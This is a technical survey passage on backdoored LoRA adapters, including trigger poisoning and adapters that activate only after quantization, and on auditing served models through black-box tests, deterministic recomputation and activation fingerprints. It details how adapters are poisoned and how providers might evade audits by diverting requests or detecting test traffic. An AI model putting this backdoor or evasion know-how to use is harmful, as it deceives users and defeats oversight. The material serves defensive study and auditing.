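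Merging an adapter changes the weights in memory, so a checksum exposes it. If the adapter is loaded separately, the base model's checksum stays correct even though the answers come from $W'$. A declaration of what the server runs should therefore identify the adapter as well as the base model, and state whether the operator merged them.

Like steering vectors, adapters circulate on public hubs. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, reports that Hugging Face hosts hundreds of thousands of them. Unlike base models, which usually come from companies, most adapters come from individual developers, and users have little evidence of who those developers are or what data they used.

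### Backdoors in adapters

A small amount of poisoned data is enough to put a backdoor in an adapter. Lelle trained adapters for Qwen2.5 1.5B that label each prompt as an attack or as harmless. The backdoor was meant to make the model label any attack as harmless if it cited a particular internet standard. With 25 poisoned examples, about 4% of the training set, this worked on all 60 attacks in the test. Accuracy on ordinary inputs was 95.7%, the same as for an adapter trained without poison, so testing accuracy on those inputs would not have revealed the backdoor.

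The attack almost never succeeded with 10 poisoned examples, but it succeeded 31% of the time with 15 and 94% of the time with 24. A larger model, Qwen2.5 7B, needed fewer examples. Five gave a 58% success rate, and 15 were enough for the full effect. Success also depended on the adapter's rank. With 25 examples, the success rate was 53% at rank 8 and 100% at ranks 16 and 32.

The backdoor also responded to inputs that weren't in the poisoned data. On the 1.5B model, citations of other standards in the same series triggered it 96% of the time, but similar citations of other bodies' standards did so only 17% of the time. When Lelle used the same trigger on Llama 3.2 1B, the backdoor became tied to the word "per" at the start of the phrase instead, and any input that began with that word triggered it about 90% of the time. An attacker may not know exactly what will trigger their own backdoor,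 which makes an auditor's search even harder.

An attacker doesn't need the original training data to backdoor a LoRA adapter. In *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) made backdoored copies of six adapters that other people had published for tasks such as answering medical questions and masking personal data. The copies kept the original skill. The attack succeeded about as often as earlier methods, and on four of the adapters the backdoor went off by accident 50–70% less often. An attacker could republish such a copy as the original or as an improved version.

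Attack success rates vary considerably between models and tasks. In *LoRA-Patch*, Huo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained maths adapters with 5% poisoned data so that a trigger would make the model comply with harmful requests. The average success rate over five kinds of trigger was 74–78% on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For their survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) reran several attacks on fine-tuned models under the same conditions and found no simple trend with size. Some methods that had succeeded on older models were much less effective on newer ones, and a backdoor reported to spread between languages in larger models failed completely in models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. Results on one small model are therefore weak evidence about a large commercial one.

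Users also combine adapters, for example to give a model two skills. Combining them adds their updates together, and this doesn't remove a backdoor. The November 2026 paper on quantized deployments cites LoRATK, work from 2025 in which an attacker trains a backdoor once and merges it into many task adapters. Chen, Sun and their co-authors also made their finished file by merging the clean adapter with a heavily poisoned one.

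However, averaging two adapters halves the strength of each, which can disable some backdoors. In the experiments described next, halving reduced the attack's success rate from 94% to 0.2% on one task but only from 99% to 30% on another.

### An adapter that waits for quantization

Quantizing a model can trigger a hidden attack, but earlier attacks of this kind required the attacker to prepare the main model's weights. In November 2026, Li and colleagues put the attack in the adapter instead. The victim tests the adapter with a genuine base model at full precision, and it behaves well. When the victim then quantizes the base model to save memory, the adapter starts causing the mistakes the attacker chose.

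Rounding error in the quantized base model triggers the adapter's attack. The server computes with $W + BA$ at full precision and with $Q(W) + BA$ after quantization, where $Q(W)$ is the rounded base model. The difference, $Q(W) - W$, comes from ordinary rounding and is present in every honest quantized deployment. The attack needs no secret phrase because it affects a whole class of inputs, such as requests about a prohibited subject.

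They tried it on three tasks. A moderation adapter for Llama 3.1 8B had to call unsafe requests safe, a finance adapter for Mistral 7B had to call bad news neutral, and a tool-calling adapter for Qwen3 4B had to pick the wrong function. The table gives the share of targeted inputs on which the attack succeeded:

| Base model's format | Moderation | Finance | Tool calling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 7% | 1% | 0% |
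| Five 4-bit formats used in preparation | 48–94% | 94–100% | 88–98% |
| Nine new configurations of three of those formats | 25–94% | 39–99.7% | 33–96% |
| Other 4-bit software | 44% | 40–78% | 44–55% |
| 8-bit | 12% | 16% | 12% |

The untampered moderation adapter also made the targeted mistake 7% of the time at full precision, so a 7% rate is not evidence of an attack.

The attacker doesn't know the victim's configuration, but knows the base model and can try the common quantization methods on it beforehand. The most important result is that the adapter still succeeded in at least 40% of cases at 4 bits with software it wasn't prepared for. At 8 bits, where the rounding error is smaller, the attack was much weaker.

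Merging the adapter into the base model before quantizing did not reliably stop the attack. Its average success rate fell to 54% for moderation, 43% for finance and 63% for tool calling, but individual results ranged from 1.6% to 98.4%. When only 1% of the examples carried the attacker's label, the attack still worked after quantization 37% of the time for moderation and 48% for tool calling. All three base models are small, and each adapter makes one narrow kind of decision, so it is unclear how well the attack would work on open-ended answers.

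### Testing and repairing adapters

The simplest and most effective defence against this attack is to give each adapter the same labelled questions before and after quantization and count the correct answers that become wrong. When Li and colleagues tried this on 15 combinations of task and format, the test rejected the attacked adapter every time in 14 and 99% of the time in the other. It wrongly rejected the honest adapter in at most 4% of trials. However, the auditor needs correct answers for the affected class of inputs and must choose how many new errors to tolerate. For two tasks the limit was 30 new errors in a group of 60 questions, so an attack on a small part of one group could have passed.

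An operator who finds such an adapter can train it further on the quantized base model. Doing so with at most 256 trusted examples reduced the attack's average success rate to 5.9%, 0.5% and 0% on the three tasks. Deleting the smallest 30% of the adapter's weights instead left that rate at 68–99%.

An ordinary backdoor works the same way in each format, so comparing formats won't expose it. Lelle instead put 21 phrases in front of test inputs and looked for any that changed the filter's answers. When some of the phrases resembled the trigger, this test perfectly separated 30 poisoned adapters from 4 clean ones. When none did, it caught 25 or 26 of the 30, depending on the statistic, and missed only adapters whose backdoors were unreliable. One of the two statistics failed completely on a different trigger made of common English words.

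The lack of false alarms means little because the threshold was set at the highest score among the four clean adapters, so none of them could exceed it. Even if the threshold had been fixed in advance, seeing no false alarms on four adapters would be compatible with a true false-alarm rate of about 50%.

Lelle also scanned the weights without running the model. Poisoning made the size of the update vary more from one part of the adapter to another, and on Qwen2.5 1.5B this measure separated poisoned from clean adapters in all 34 cases, including those the phrases had missed. On the 7B model, however, its score fell from 1.0 (perfect) to 0.65 (guessing gives 0.5), because random differences between training runs outweighed the effect of the poison. A threshold set at rank 16 caught no poisoned adapters at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. An auditor would need clean adapters for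 each base model and rank, and few people who download an adapter have those.

Weight scans may also have trouble detecting the quantization attack. In all three tasks, the overall size of the attacked adapter's update was within 1% of the original's. Li and colleagues didn't test Lelle's measure, which might work better than the ones they used.

LoRA-Patch tries to suppress a backdoor without finding its trigger. It compares the direction in the activations that controls refusal in the trusted base model with the same direction after the adapter is in place. In the experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, backdoored adapters moved this direction much further than a clean one did. The patch then steers the activations back during inference and leaves both sets of weights unchanged. Huo and colleagues report these averages over five backdoors:

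| Model | Attack success, no defence | With LoRA-Patch | Maths accuracy, no defence | With LoRA-Patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 77% | 39% | 72% | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 40% | 71% | 69% |
| Mistral 7B | 78% | 50% | 60% | 57% |

The patch took about 15 seconds to build and is a clear improvement on three other defences, which left the average attack success rate between 72% and 80%. But an attacker who knows the trigger would still succeed in about four or five of every ten attempts on average, and can usually try again. All five backdoors were meant to weaken refusals. Like the refusal-based defence against poisoned steering vectors, the patch would probably miss a backdoor with another aim, such as making the model call the wrong function.

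The patch is a set of steering vectors, so installing it changes the computation for every request, and the operator has to add it to the declared configuration.

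## First approach: test the service from outside

Most of the defences described so far are for an operator, who can inspect files, weights or activations, whereas a customer sees only the replies. In a black-box audit, the auditor sends requests like any other customer and compares the replies with those of a reference model, a trusted copy of the declared model.

The main advantages of testing from outside are practical. Recomputing answers, proving them mathematically and attesting the hardware all depend to some degree on the provider, who has to keep records, generate proofs or install the right machines. A dishonest provider can decline to do any of these, but would find it much harder to refuse an audit that arrives as ordinary paid traffic. Any customer can run such an audit today, usually for less than a dollar. The auditor also doesn't have to guess in advance what went wrong, because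 a wrong model, a coarser number format, a hidden instruction and a faulty sampler can all change the answers.

### Comparing two sets of answers

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2025) treats the audit as a two-sample test, a standard problem in statistics. The auditor collects one set of answers from the reference model and another from the service, using the same prompts and sampling settings. The auditor then estimates how often a gap at least this large would appear if both sets came from the same distribution.

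They measured the gap with the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. Let $x$ and $x'$ be two independent answers from the reference, $y$ and $y'$ two from the service, and $k$ a score for how similar two answers are. Then

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,k(x,x') + \mathbb{E}\,k(y,y') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(x,y).$$

The first two terms measure the similarity between answers from the same source, and the last measures the similarity between answers from different sources. If the sources are identical, the terms cancel to zero.

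Suppose each answer is a single token, "yes" or "no", and $k$ is 1 when two answers are equal and 0 otherwise. The reference model answers "yes" 70% of the time and the service 50%. Two reference answers agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, and two service answers agree with probability 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. A reference answer and a service answer agree with probability 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.5. The squared MMD is therefore 0.58 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.08.

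An auditor has only samples, so even an honest service will seem to differ a little. With 100 answers from each side, the measured gap exceeds about 0.04 by chance in one out of 20 audits of an honest service. With only 10 answers from each side, that figure rises to nearly 0.4, so a true gap of 0.08 would be indistinguishable from chance. Audits therefore combine many prompts. To set the threshold, the auditor can pool all the answers, split them at random into two sets, and measure the gap, repeating this about a thousand times to see how large a gap chance produces.

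Longer answers need a different $k$, because two 50-token answers are almost never identical. Gao and colleagues counted the positions where two answers to the same prompt had the same token. They used 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a passage from Wikipedia, with an average of ten answers per prompt. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test had a median power of 77.4%, meaning it detected a typical alteration in about 77 of 100 audits. The alterations were three lower-precision formats and a watermark, a statistical pattern that marks text as machine-written. The test was worst at distinguishing 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones.

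That figure assumes the auditor can see tokens. Many services return only text, so the auditor has to compare characters, which is harder. With Llama 3.1 8B as the reference, the test still detected a 4-bit copy or a model from another family every time, and the 70-billion-parameter version 75% of the time. But it detected an 8-bit copy only 7% of the time, barely more often than it would flag an honest service.

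The test was better at detecting retraining. After Llama 3 8B was trained for one pass on 1,000 examples of computer code, the test detected a change in how it continued Wikipedia passages more than half the time. The test might therefore have revealed the substitute model at Prime Intellect, which capability scores did not, but nobody has tried it on that model.

### Eleven of 31 Llama services

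In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues audited 31 endpoints at nine companies that served four Llama models. An endpoint failed only if its answers differed from those of both the full-precision and the 16-bit weights. Eleven failed, when chance alone should have produced fewer than one failure. All four of Perplexity's endpoints and three of Amazon's failed, while Azure, Deepinfra and Together AI passed every test. One of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, which the paper discloses. Anyone can repeat the audit with the published code.

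The failures show that customers received a different distribution of answers from the one Meta's weights produce, but not that any company swapped the model. Perplexity's answers were less varied than the reference's, which a changed sampling setting could cause as easily as different weights. Still, some gaps were large. The answers from Perplexity's Llama 3 8B were about as far from those of Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo's were. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed any optimisation that affects the output.

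### One-word answers

Newer tests are cheaper because they exploit the fact that language models are bad at choosing at random. When asked 30 times for a random number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47 and Llama 3.3 favoured 53. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, July 2026) uses these biases as fingerprints to identify models. Bruckner collected one-word answers from 165 models on ten tasks, such as naming a colour or flipping a coin, in four languages, for $34.

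To check a service, the auditor measures how far its answers are from the stored fingerprint and rejects the service if the distance exceeds a threshold. With the threshold set so that false alarms and missed substitutes are equally common, Bruckner reports an error rate of 7.3% with all 40 questions, 9.5% with 16 questions (240 requests) and 10.6% with eight (120 requests).

An error rate of 7.3% is too high to justify accusing a provider. If 50 of 1,000 services had swapped their model, the test would catch about 46 of them and wrongly flag about 69 honest ones, so most of its alarms would be false. The test is better suited to choosing which services to investigate further. It also performs worse when the reference comes from a different provider. When a genuine service was paired at random with an impostor, the genuine one had the smaller distance 97% of the time if both samples came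 from the same mix of providers, but only 88% of the time across providers.

In the survey, Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own model, was as close to an open-weight Qwen model as two samples of a single model usually are. Of 34 pairs of providers serving the same model, ten differed by more than Bruckner's cut-off. Bruckner overstates this result by saying that the ten differed more than two distinct models typically do, since about 95% of pairs of distinct models also exceed the cut-off. The paper presents both findings as statistical deviations, and updated weights or permitted quantization could explain some of them.

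In October 2026, Miao, Huang and colleagues improved on these error rates in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* They asked only five multiple-choice questions, but 50 times each, and compared the answers with 1,000 stored answers per question, which for most models came from the developer's own service. Their 16 models included GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. For the four models they studied most closely, the audit reached the right verdict more than 99.5% of the time and cost between $0.003 and $0.048. Part of the improvement probably comes from asking each question more often and from using a much larger reference sample. Like other tests of text, however, the audit can reject the right model, and for some models a small change to the settings caused this.

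### Which tool an agent picks

That weakness matters because providers often alter prompts. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared token counts at 75 OpenRouter endpoints and found that 44% did not match the model's official chat template. They also ran the 2024 test on five models with unchanged weights. Adding a system message containing a single space made the test reject three of them.

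AgentProv, published in August, records which tool the model calls and ignores the wording of its answers. In each of its 20 situations, the model gets a request and several tools that do the same job, such as sending an email through Gmail, Outlook or Yahoo. The request favours none of the tools, and the software shuffles their order so that position doesn't matter. Models acquire stable preferences among such tools during training. The test compares these preferences as in the yes-or-no example, with $k$ equal to 1 when two calls in the same situation are to the same tool.

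With 50 requests per situation, or 1,000 in all, AgentProv distinguished all 630 pairs formed from 36 open-weight models and never rejected a model when comparing it with itself. With half as many requests, it missed one pair. Every pair consisted of two different models, so these results don't show that AgentProv would detect a quantized copy of the correct model.

| Test | Requests per audit | Substitutes detected | Honest services rejected |
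|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, text only | 250 | 75–100% for Llama 3.1 8B | 5% by design |
| Bruckner, 16 questions | 240 | about 90% | about 10% |
| Wang and colleagues | 1,000 | 630 of 630 | 0 of 36 |
| Miao and colleagues | 250 | over 99% for four models | 5% by design |

These figures come from different sets of models, and all of them depend on the service using the same prompt and settings as the reference. Wang and colleagues tested what happens when the prompt differs by giving five unchanged models three different system messages each. AgentProv wrongly rejected one of the 15 combinations (7%), compared with ten (67%) for the 2024 test and eight (53%) for a third method. One error in 15 is compatible with a true rate from 0.2% to 32%, but the advantage over the 2024 test is too large to be due to chance.

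Those ten rejections were false alarms if the auditor only wanted to know whether the model was genuine, because it was. But a customer whose provider secretly adds a system prompt is not getting the declared configuration, so it is useful to detect the addition. AgentProv would probably have missed the edit to Grok's prompt, since an instruction about South African politics has no bearing on which email tool a model picks.

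An auditor can learn more by testing both the text a service produces and its choice of tools. If the text has changed but the choice of tools hasn't, an altered prompt or template is a more likely cause than a different model. Of nine third-party endpoints, AgentProv accepted seven and the 2024 test accepted one. These results fit that explanation, but nobody outside the companies knows what the endpoints were running.

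### A developer tests its own resellers

Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that develops the Kimi models, publishes their weights, and other companies also run them. In 2025 it released a benchmark because performance varied between vendors and customers had no easy way to check, according to Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"*. The benchmark sends a fixed set of conversations to a vendor and compares its tool calls with those of Moonshot's own service, as EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* describes. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* lists results from 15 November 2025, in which Kimi K2 Thinking made 1,958 tool calls on Moonshot's service and 1,703 at the provider Fireworks. All the calls from both were in the correct format, so checking the format alone would not have revealed the difference.

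The company extended these checks when it released Kimi K2.6 in 2026. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* reports that many complaints about poor scores came from wrong sampling settings, but that differences between third-party services and the company's own were widespread. The new suite first checks that a vendor enforces the required settings. It then runs five benchmarks, each aimed at a particular kind of fault. Long mathematics problems, for example, reveal quantization damage that short tests miss. The full run takes about 15 hours on two eight-processor servers, so it suits vendors and specialists more than ordinary customers.

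These checks seem to work well for catching honest mistakes. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer who used the earlier benchmark to debug Kimi K2 on vLLM, and recommends versions of the model with updated chat templates. The checks protect much less against a dishonest vendor, who can study the public prompts and treat them specially. Moonshot also competes with the vendors it measures and uses its own service as the standard, so customers have to trust that the standard is good.

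### Providers that try to pass the test

Cai and colleagues tested detection methods against providers who try to avoid being caught, and concluded in 2025 that software-only methods are "fundamentally unreliable". Given the later results, that is too pessimistic for a provider who replaces the model for every request and takes no precautions, but it is still a reasonable concern with more careful providers.

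A careful provider can choose a substitute that is hard to detect. Cai and colleagues found that tests on text need many requests and fail against subtle substitutions. The 7% detection rate for an 8-bit copy of Llama 3.1 8B is an example of this. Some services also return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to its tokens, which carry far more information than text. In production, however, the tests that used them failed because of nondeterminism. A provider can also stop returning log probabilities.

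Mixing makes detection harder still. If a provider diverts a random share $q$ of requests from the declared model $M$ to a substitute $M'$, then

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2\big(M,\,(1-q)M + qM'\big) = q^2\,\mathrm{MMD}^2(M, M').$$

If the provider diverts only one request in ten, the squared gap in the yes-or-no example shrinks from 0.08 to 0.0008, and the auditor needs about 100 times as many answers to detect it. In August 2025, Anthropic's systems at first misrouted 0.8% of requests. At that rate, the squared gap shrinks by a factor of more than 15,000, so an outside audit would almost certainly have missed the fault.

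AgentProv's measurements follow this formula closely once sampling noise is subtracted. When the provider diverted GPT-4o requests to GPT-4o mini, the test detected the substitution at 60% of requests but not at 50%. When it diverted GPT-5.4 requests to GPT-5.4 mini, the test detected the substitution at 70% but not at 60%. A provider who diverts half the requests still keeps about half the savings, although Wang and colleagues argue that having to serve the genuine model so often limits what a cheating provider can gain. To catch a provider who diverts 1%, an auditor would need roughly 3,000 times as many requests as in the first experiment.

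Miao and colleagues showed in simulations that an auditor can estimate the share of requests a provider diverts, and that the estimate improves with more requests. Their method assumes that the provider diverts audit requests as often as any others. If the provider recognises audit requests and sends them all to the genuine model, this assumption fails, and extra requests don't help because every answer the auditor receives comes from that model.

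### Questions the provider has not seen

Bruckner suggests addressing that last problem by avoiding fixed test prompts. An auditor can keep making up new ways to ask for a random city or colour and mix them with normal traffic. To pass, a provider would have to imitate the declared model's answers to arbitrary everyday questions, and it would then have little to gain by not running that model.

The argument is sensible, but Bruckner left the experiment on reworded questions to future work. The method also repeats each question many times and requires a one-word answer, a pattern that a provider could learn to recognise whatever the wording. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a test designed to avoid recognisable patterns. The test ranks the service's answers against those of a genuine copy of the model running on the auditor's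 own machine. If the service runs the same genuine model, every rank is equally likely. This is the third method in the comparison of system messages, where it was wrong in eight of 15 cases.

Wang and colleagues provide better evidence that unseen questions can expose an imitating model. They trained a small Qwen model to copy a larger one's tool choices in 48 situations. It passed the audit on those but failed on 12 new ones. Instructing a substitute to imitate the declared model, even with examples of its choices, didn't work at all. An auditor who keeps some situations private can therefore catch a provider who has prepared for the published ones.

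A stored fingerprint works only for the questions used to collect it, so an auditor who asks new questions needs new answers from the reference model. Collecting them costs little (Miao and colleagues paid at most $0.96 for 5,000 reference answers on the four models they priced), but the auditor must have access to a genuine copy of the model each time. New questions also don't help if the provider chooses which model to serve based on the customer. It could serve the genuine model to new accounts and the substitute to established ones, and then only an audit through an established account would reveal the swap.

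### When only the developer has the weights

For an open-weight model, the auditor can download the weights and run the reference. Nobody outside the company can do this with a closed model such as GPT-6 or Claude, so the auditor has to use the developer's own service as the reference, which is enough to check a reseller. Wang and colleagues compared nine OpenAI models on OpenRouter with the same models bought directly from OpenAI, and AgentProv accepted all nine. Users of shadow APIs who can't buy from the developer depend on somebody else to collect a reference.

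The comparison doesn't check the developer. If a company quietly quantized its model for all customers, the official service and an honest reseller would both change, and the test would still find no difference between them. A customer can't check a single answer by replaying it with a shared random seed either, since that also requires the weights.

The remaining option is to compare the service with its own past. Gao and colleagues note that the reference sample can come from the same endpoint at an earlier date, so an auditor can save answers on the day a model is released and check for changes later. This works best when the developer promises to keep a named version fixed, because otherwise a change could come from either an announced update or a secret downgrade. The method can't detect a developer who has served a weakened model since the first day.

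## Second approach: recompute a sample of answers on trusted machines

A verifier who has the model's weights can check individual answers as well as distributions of answers. The verifier picks some requests the service has already answered, runs the declared model on the same requests using a trusted machine, and compares the results with the service's answers. Unlike a two-sample test, this doesn't require many fresh answers to the same prompt, and the simplest version adds almost no work for the provider.

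Checking an answer also takes less machine time than writing it. A server writes one token at a time and has to load the weights from memory again for each one. The verifier already has the whole answer, so it can compute the logits at every position in a single pass through the model, called prefill. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) puts the throughput of prefill at three to five times that of ordinary generation.

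### Why honest runs disagree

Honest servers often fail the simplest check, which requires their answer to be identical to the trusted machine's. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, ran the same prompt 1,000 times through Qwen-3-235B. The runs produced 80 different answers, even though the server always took the most likely token, so sampling added no randomness.

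As with compilers, the differences start with rounding, which makes a total depend on the order in which the numbers are added. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a test in which adding the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders gave 102 different totals.

Thinking Machines Lab argues that the order of additions in a language model changes because the batch size changes. Many engineers instead blame the chip's parallel cores, which finish in an unpredictable order, but multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times gives the same result to the last bit. A kernel, the small program that carries out one operation on the chip, splits its work according to how many requests it is processing. In a large batch, each core can compute a whole sum by itself. In a small batch, that would leave some cores idle, so the kernel divides one sum among several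 cores and combines the parts. A user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server.

Such a difference rarely changes a token, but when it does, the model continues from different text, and the rest of the answer can differ too.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) measured this on a commercial service. The researchers sent one prompt to OpenAI's GPT-4o mini 1,000 times with the same random seed, the number that determines a sampler's random draws. After about 95% of the distinct openings they recorded, the model always continued with the same token. When they ran Llama 3.1 8B on their own machine, the figure was 99.8%. The two tests also used different models, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the view that server load causes much of the variation.

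### Deterministic kernels

A batch-invariant kernel adds each sum in the same order regardless of batch size. With such kernels, the 1,000 runs all produced the same answer, according to a summary of *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* on OpenAI's developer forum. In less than a year, vLLM and another open-source engine, SGLang, added modes based on this idea, and DeepSeek built such kernels into the training software for its V4 model (*Vosti*, 2026).

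The early kernels were slow. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a test in which only one of a server's 11 requests needed a reproducible answer. That request forced the whole batch onto the slower kernels, and throughput fell by 56%. This may be why, as of January 2026, operators used deterministic modes mainly for debugging and verification.

Later designs slow inference less. *EigenAI* (2026) reports about 1.8% more latency, using kernels written for one generation of Nvidia chips and a fixed set of software. *CoRun* (August 2026) describes a server that keeps the ordinary fast kernels but controls the size of the batches they process, using padding to fill them. Its throughput was 15–324% higher than that of batch-invariant inference. These figures have different baselines, so they don't show which design is fastest, but an operator who wants reproducible answers no longer has to give up half the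 server's speed.

Reproducibility is still incomplete. In September 2026, *Vosti* tested the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang while varying the batch size, the way the engine divides long prompts, the reuse of stored results, and whether the engine processed a text by prefill or token by token. Both engines still gave mismatched logits. Agreement between prefill and token-by-token generation is especially important for replay, because the provider generates the answer token by token and the verifier recomputes it by prefill. The paper's own engine, also called Vosti, is designed to give identical logits in all these conditions.

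Even a perfect engine of this kind covers only one deployment. A different chip or software version can change the results again, so a customer who compares several providers needs a test that tolerates small differences.

### Token-DiFR, step by step

Token-DiFR, the main method in *DiFR*, makes the sampler's randomness reproducible and then measures how far each token is from the one the verifier expected. It relies on a common way of sampling. For each token $i$ in the vocabulary, the server takes the logit $\ell_i$ and adds a random number $g_i$ generated from the seed $\sigma$, scaled by the temperature $T$:

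$$z_i = \ell_i + T\,g_i(\sigma).$$

The server outputs the token with the highest score $z_i$. If the random numbers follow a particular distribution, named after the statistician Emil Gumbel, this rule selects each token with exactly the probability the model gave it. The check then works as follows:

1. The provider answers a request with a seed that the verifier also knows.
2. The verifier runs the prompt and the provider's answer through the reference model in one pass. At every position, the logits depend on the provider's own earlier tokens, so one changed token doesn't spoil the rest of the comparison.
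3. The verifier regenerates the random numbers from the seed, computes the scores, and finds the expected token $\hat{t}$, the one with the highest score.
4. If the provider's token is $t^*$, the distance is $\delta = z_{\hat{t}} - z_{t^*}$. It is zero when the tokens match.
5. The verifier caps very large distances, averages over many tokens, and compares the average with averages from honest runs.

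Suppose the verifier's scores are 12.31 for "sofa", 12.30 for "couch" and 9.81 for "piano", and that rounding can shift any score by up to 0.02. The provider's machine might compute 12.30 for "sofa" and 12.31 for "couch", and honestly output "couch". The verifier records a distance of 0.01, which barely counts against the provider. Rounding can narrow the gap between two scores by at most 0.04, and "piano" is 2.50 behind "sofa", so if the provider's answer contains "piano", something other than rounding has changed the result.

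The measurements follow this pattern. On Llama 3.1 8B, 99.9% of honest tokens had a distance of at most 0.15, even when the provider and verifier used different chips. When the provider served a 4-bit copy, about one token in 100 had a distance above 1. (Both figures leave out the few tokens that the verifier's top-k or top-p filter would have excluded altogether.)

### How much text a check needs

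Karvonen and colleagues report that over 98% of tokens match exactly between honest runs. Their detailed results show about 99% for the two 8-billion-parameter models and 95% to nearly 100% for Qwen3-30B-A3B, depending on the hardware and software. Most tokens from the 4-bit copies also matched (92–93%), so the verifier has to combine evidence from many tokens to detect them.

The researchers measured detection by AUC, the area under the curve that plots true alarms against false ones. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen altered batch of tokens looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. These are the results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models:

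| Tokens checked | Wrong seed | 4-bit weights | 8-bit cache | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.871 | 0.707 | 0.593 | 0.505 |
| 100 | 0.9999 | 0.978 | 0.832 | 0.528 |
| 300 | 1.000 | 0.9993 | 0.922 | 0.556 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.979 | 0.624 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.769 |

(The cache holds intermediate results for earlier tokens so that the server needn't recompute them.)

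So 300 tokens, a few paragraphs of text, are enough to separate 4-bit weights from honest ones almost perfectly. A verifier who needs false alarms in fewer than 1% of honest batches needs somewhat more text. If we count only thresholds that strict, the score for 4-bit weights is 0.977 at 300 tokens and reaches 1 at 1,000.

The results also depend on which runs count as honest. Running Qwen3-30B-A3B on one standard software library produced deviations about as large as those from an 8-bit cache, so Karvonen and colleagues reasonably left that library out of the honest baseline. But a customer whose provider uses it would either get false alarms or have to accept a weaker test. When the provider and verifier used the same chips and engine, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect even the small change in temperature.

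Token-DiFR is much harder to fool than a check of average probabilities, because a provider can imitate an average in many ways, while a fixed seed usually leaves only one acceptable token at each position. Karvonen and colleagues simulated a provider who serves a quantized model and adjusts its temperature until its tokens are, on average, as probable as the genuine model's. A detector based on that average performed at nearly chance level, but Token-DiFR still worked.

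They also simulated a bug in which the server ignored the model 1% of the time and picked at random from the two most likely tokens. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, averaging the distances missed the bug, but using only the largest distances detected it perfectly with 10,000 tokens. Verifiers therefore need several summaries of the same scores, because a rare fault and a slight general loss of precision affect the scores differently.

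### Using it on real services

For an open-weight model, customers can try a version of this check today. At temperature zero the seed has no effect, so the verifier only has to check whether the provider chose the most likely token. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues sent 2,000 prompts to each of five public services running Llama 3.1 8B. Groq's answers were close to those of the 16-bit model. Silicon Flow's resembled those of an 8-bit version, which is what the company advertised. Answers from Hyperbolic, Cerebras and Deepinfra differed more from the reference. Cerebras and Deepinfra used an older chat template with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of their difference.

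A dishonest provider could serve the genuine model at temperature zero and a cheaper one at other temperatures. To check ordinary traffic, the verifier needs the seed and the exact sampling procedure, because small differences can break the match. Rinberg and colleagues note that when filtering leaves only one possible token, the program Ollama skips the random draw. A verifier that makes the draw anyway will use different random numbers from the provider's from then on.

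Many commercial services use speculative decoding, which complicates recomputation further. The server would have to record whether each token was an accepted draft, a replacement, or the extra token the main model adds when it accepts every draft, and the verifier would have to run the draft model too. Karvonen and colleagues describe such a check but haven't tested it.

### Fingerprints of the activations

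A provider that can't share seeds can instead send a compact fingerprint of the model's activations as evidence, as described in *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025). Most of the researchers worked at Prime Intellect, where an intruder later replaced a hosted model.

Every 32 tokens, the server keeps the 128 largest of the last layer's activations. Changes in the order of additions distort large values less than small ones, which can even cancel to zero. The fingerprint must record each value's position and size, so Ong and colleagues compute a polynomial that passes through all 128 points, using whole-number arithmetic with remainders. Its 128 coefficients take two bytes each, and two more bytes describe the arithmetic. The fingerprint takes 258 bytes per 32 tokens, compared with 262 kilobytes for storing the last layer's activations in full.

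The verifier recomputes the activations, finds the 128 largest, and evaluates the polynomial at their positions. If the computation was the same, the polynomial's values nearly match the recomputed ones. Ong and colleagues reject a fingerprint when more than 38 of the 128 values have a different exponent (the part of a stored number that gives its scale), or when the remaining digits differ too much. Honest runs on different hardware and software gave at most 28 exponent mismatches. An added system prompt gave at least 67, even when it only told the model to praise tacos, and a different model gave at least 125.

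On Llama 2 13B, making the fingerprint took 0.26 milliseconds per token, and checking it took 81 milliseconds. Both steps are fast, but the provider has to modify its server and send about eight extra bytes per token.

The method made no errors in these tests, which involved four models and fairly obvious changes. Ong and colleagues expect small prompt edits and light retraining to be much harder to detect. They also found only a narrow margin between 8-bit and 16-bit computation. Nobody has published a test on a model with its refusals removed, so we don't know whether the fingerprint would have exposed the substitute at Prime Intellect.

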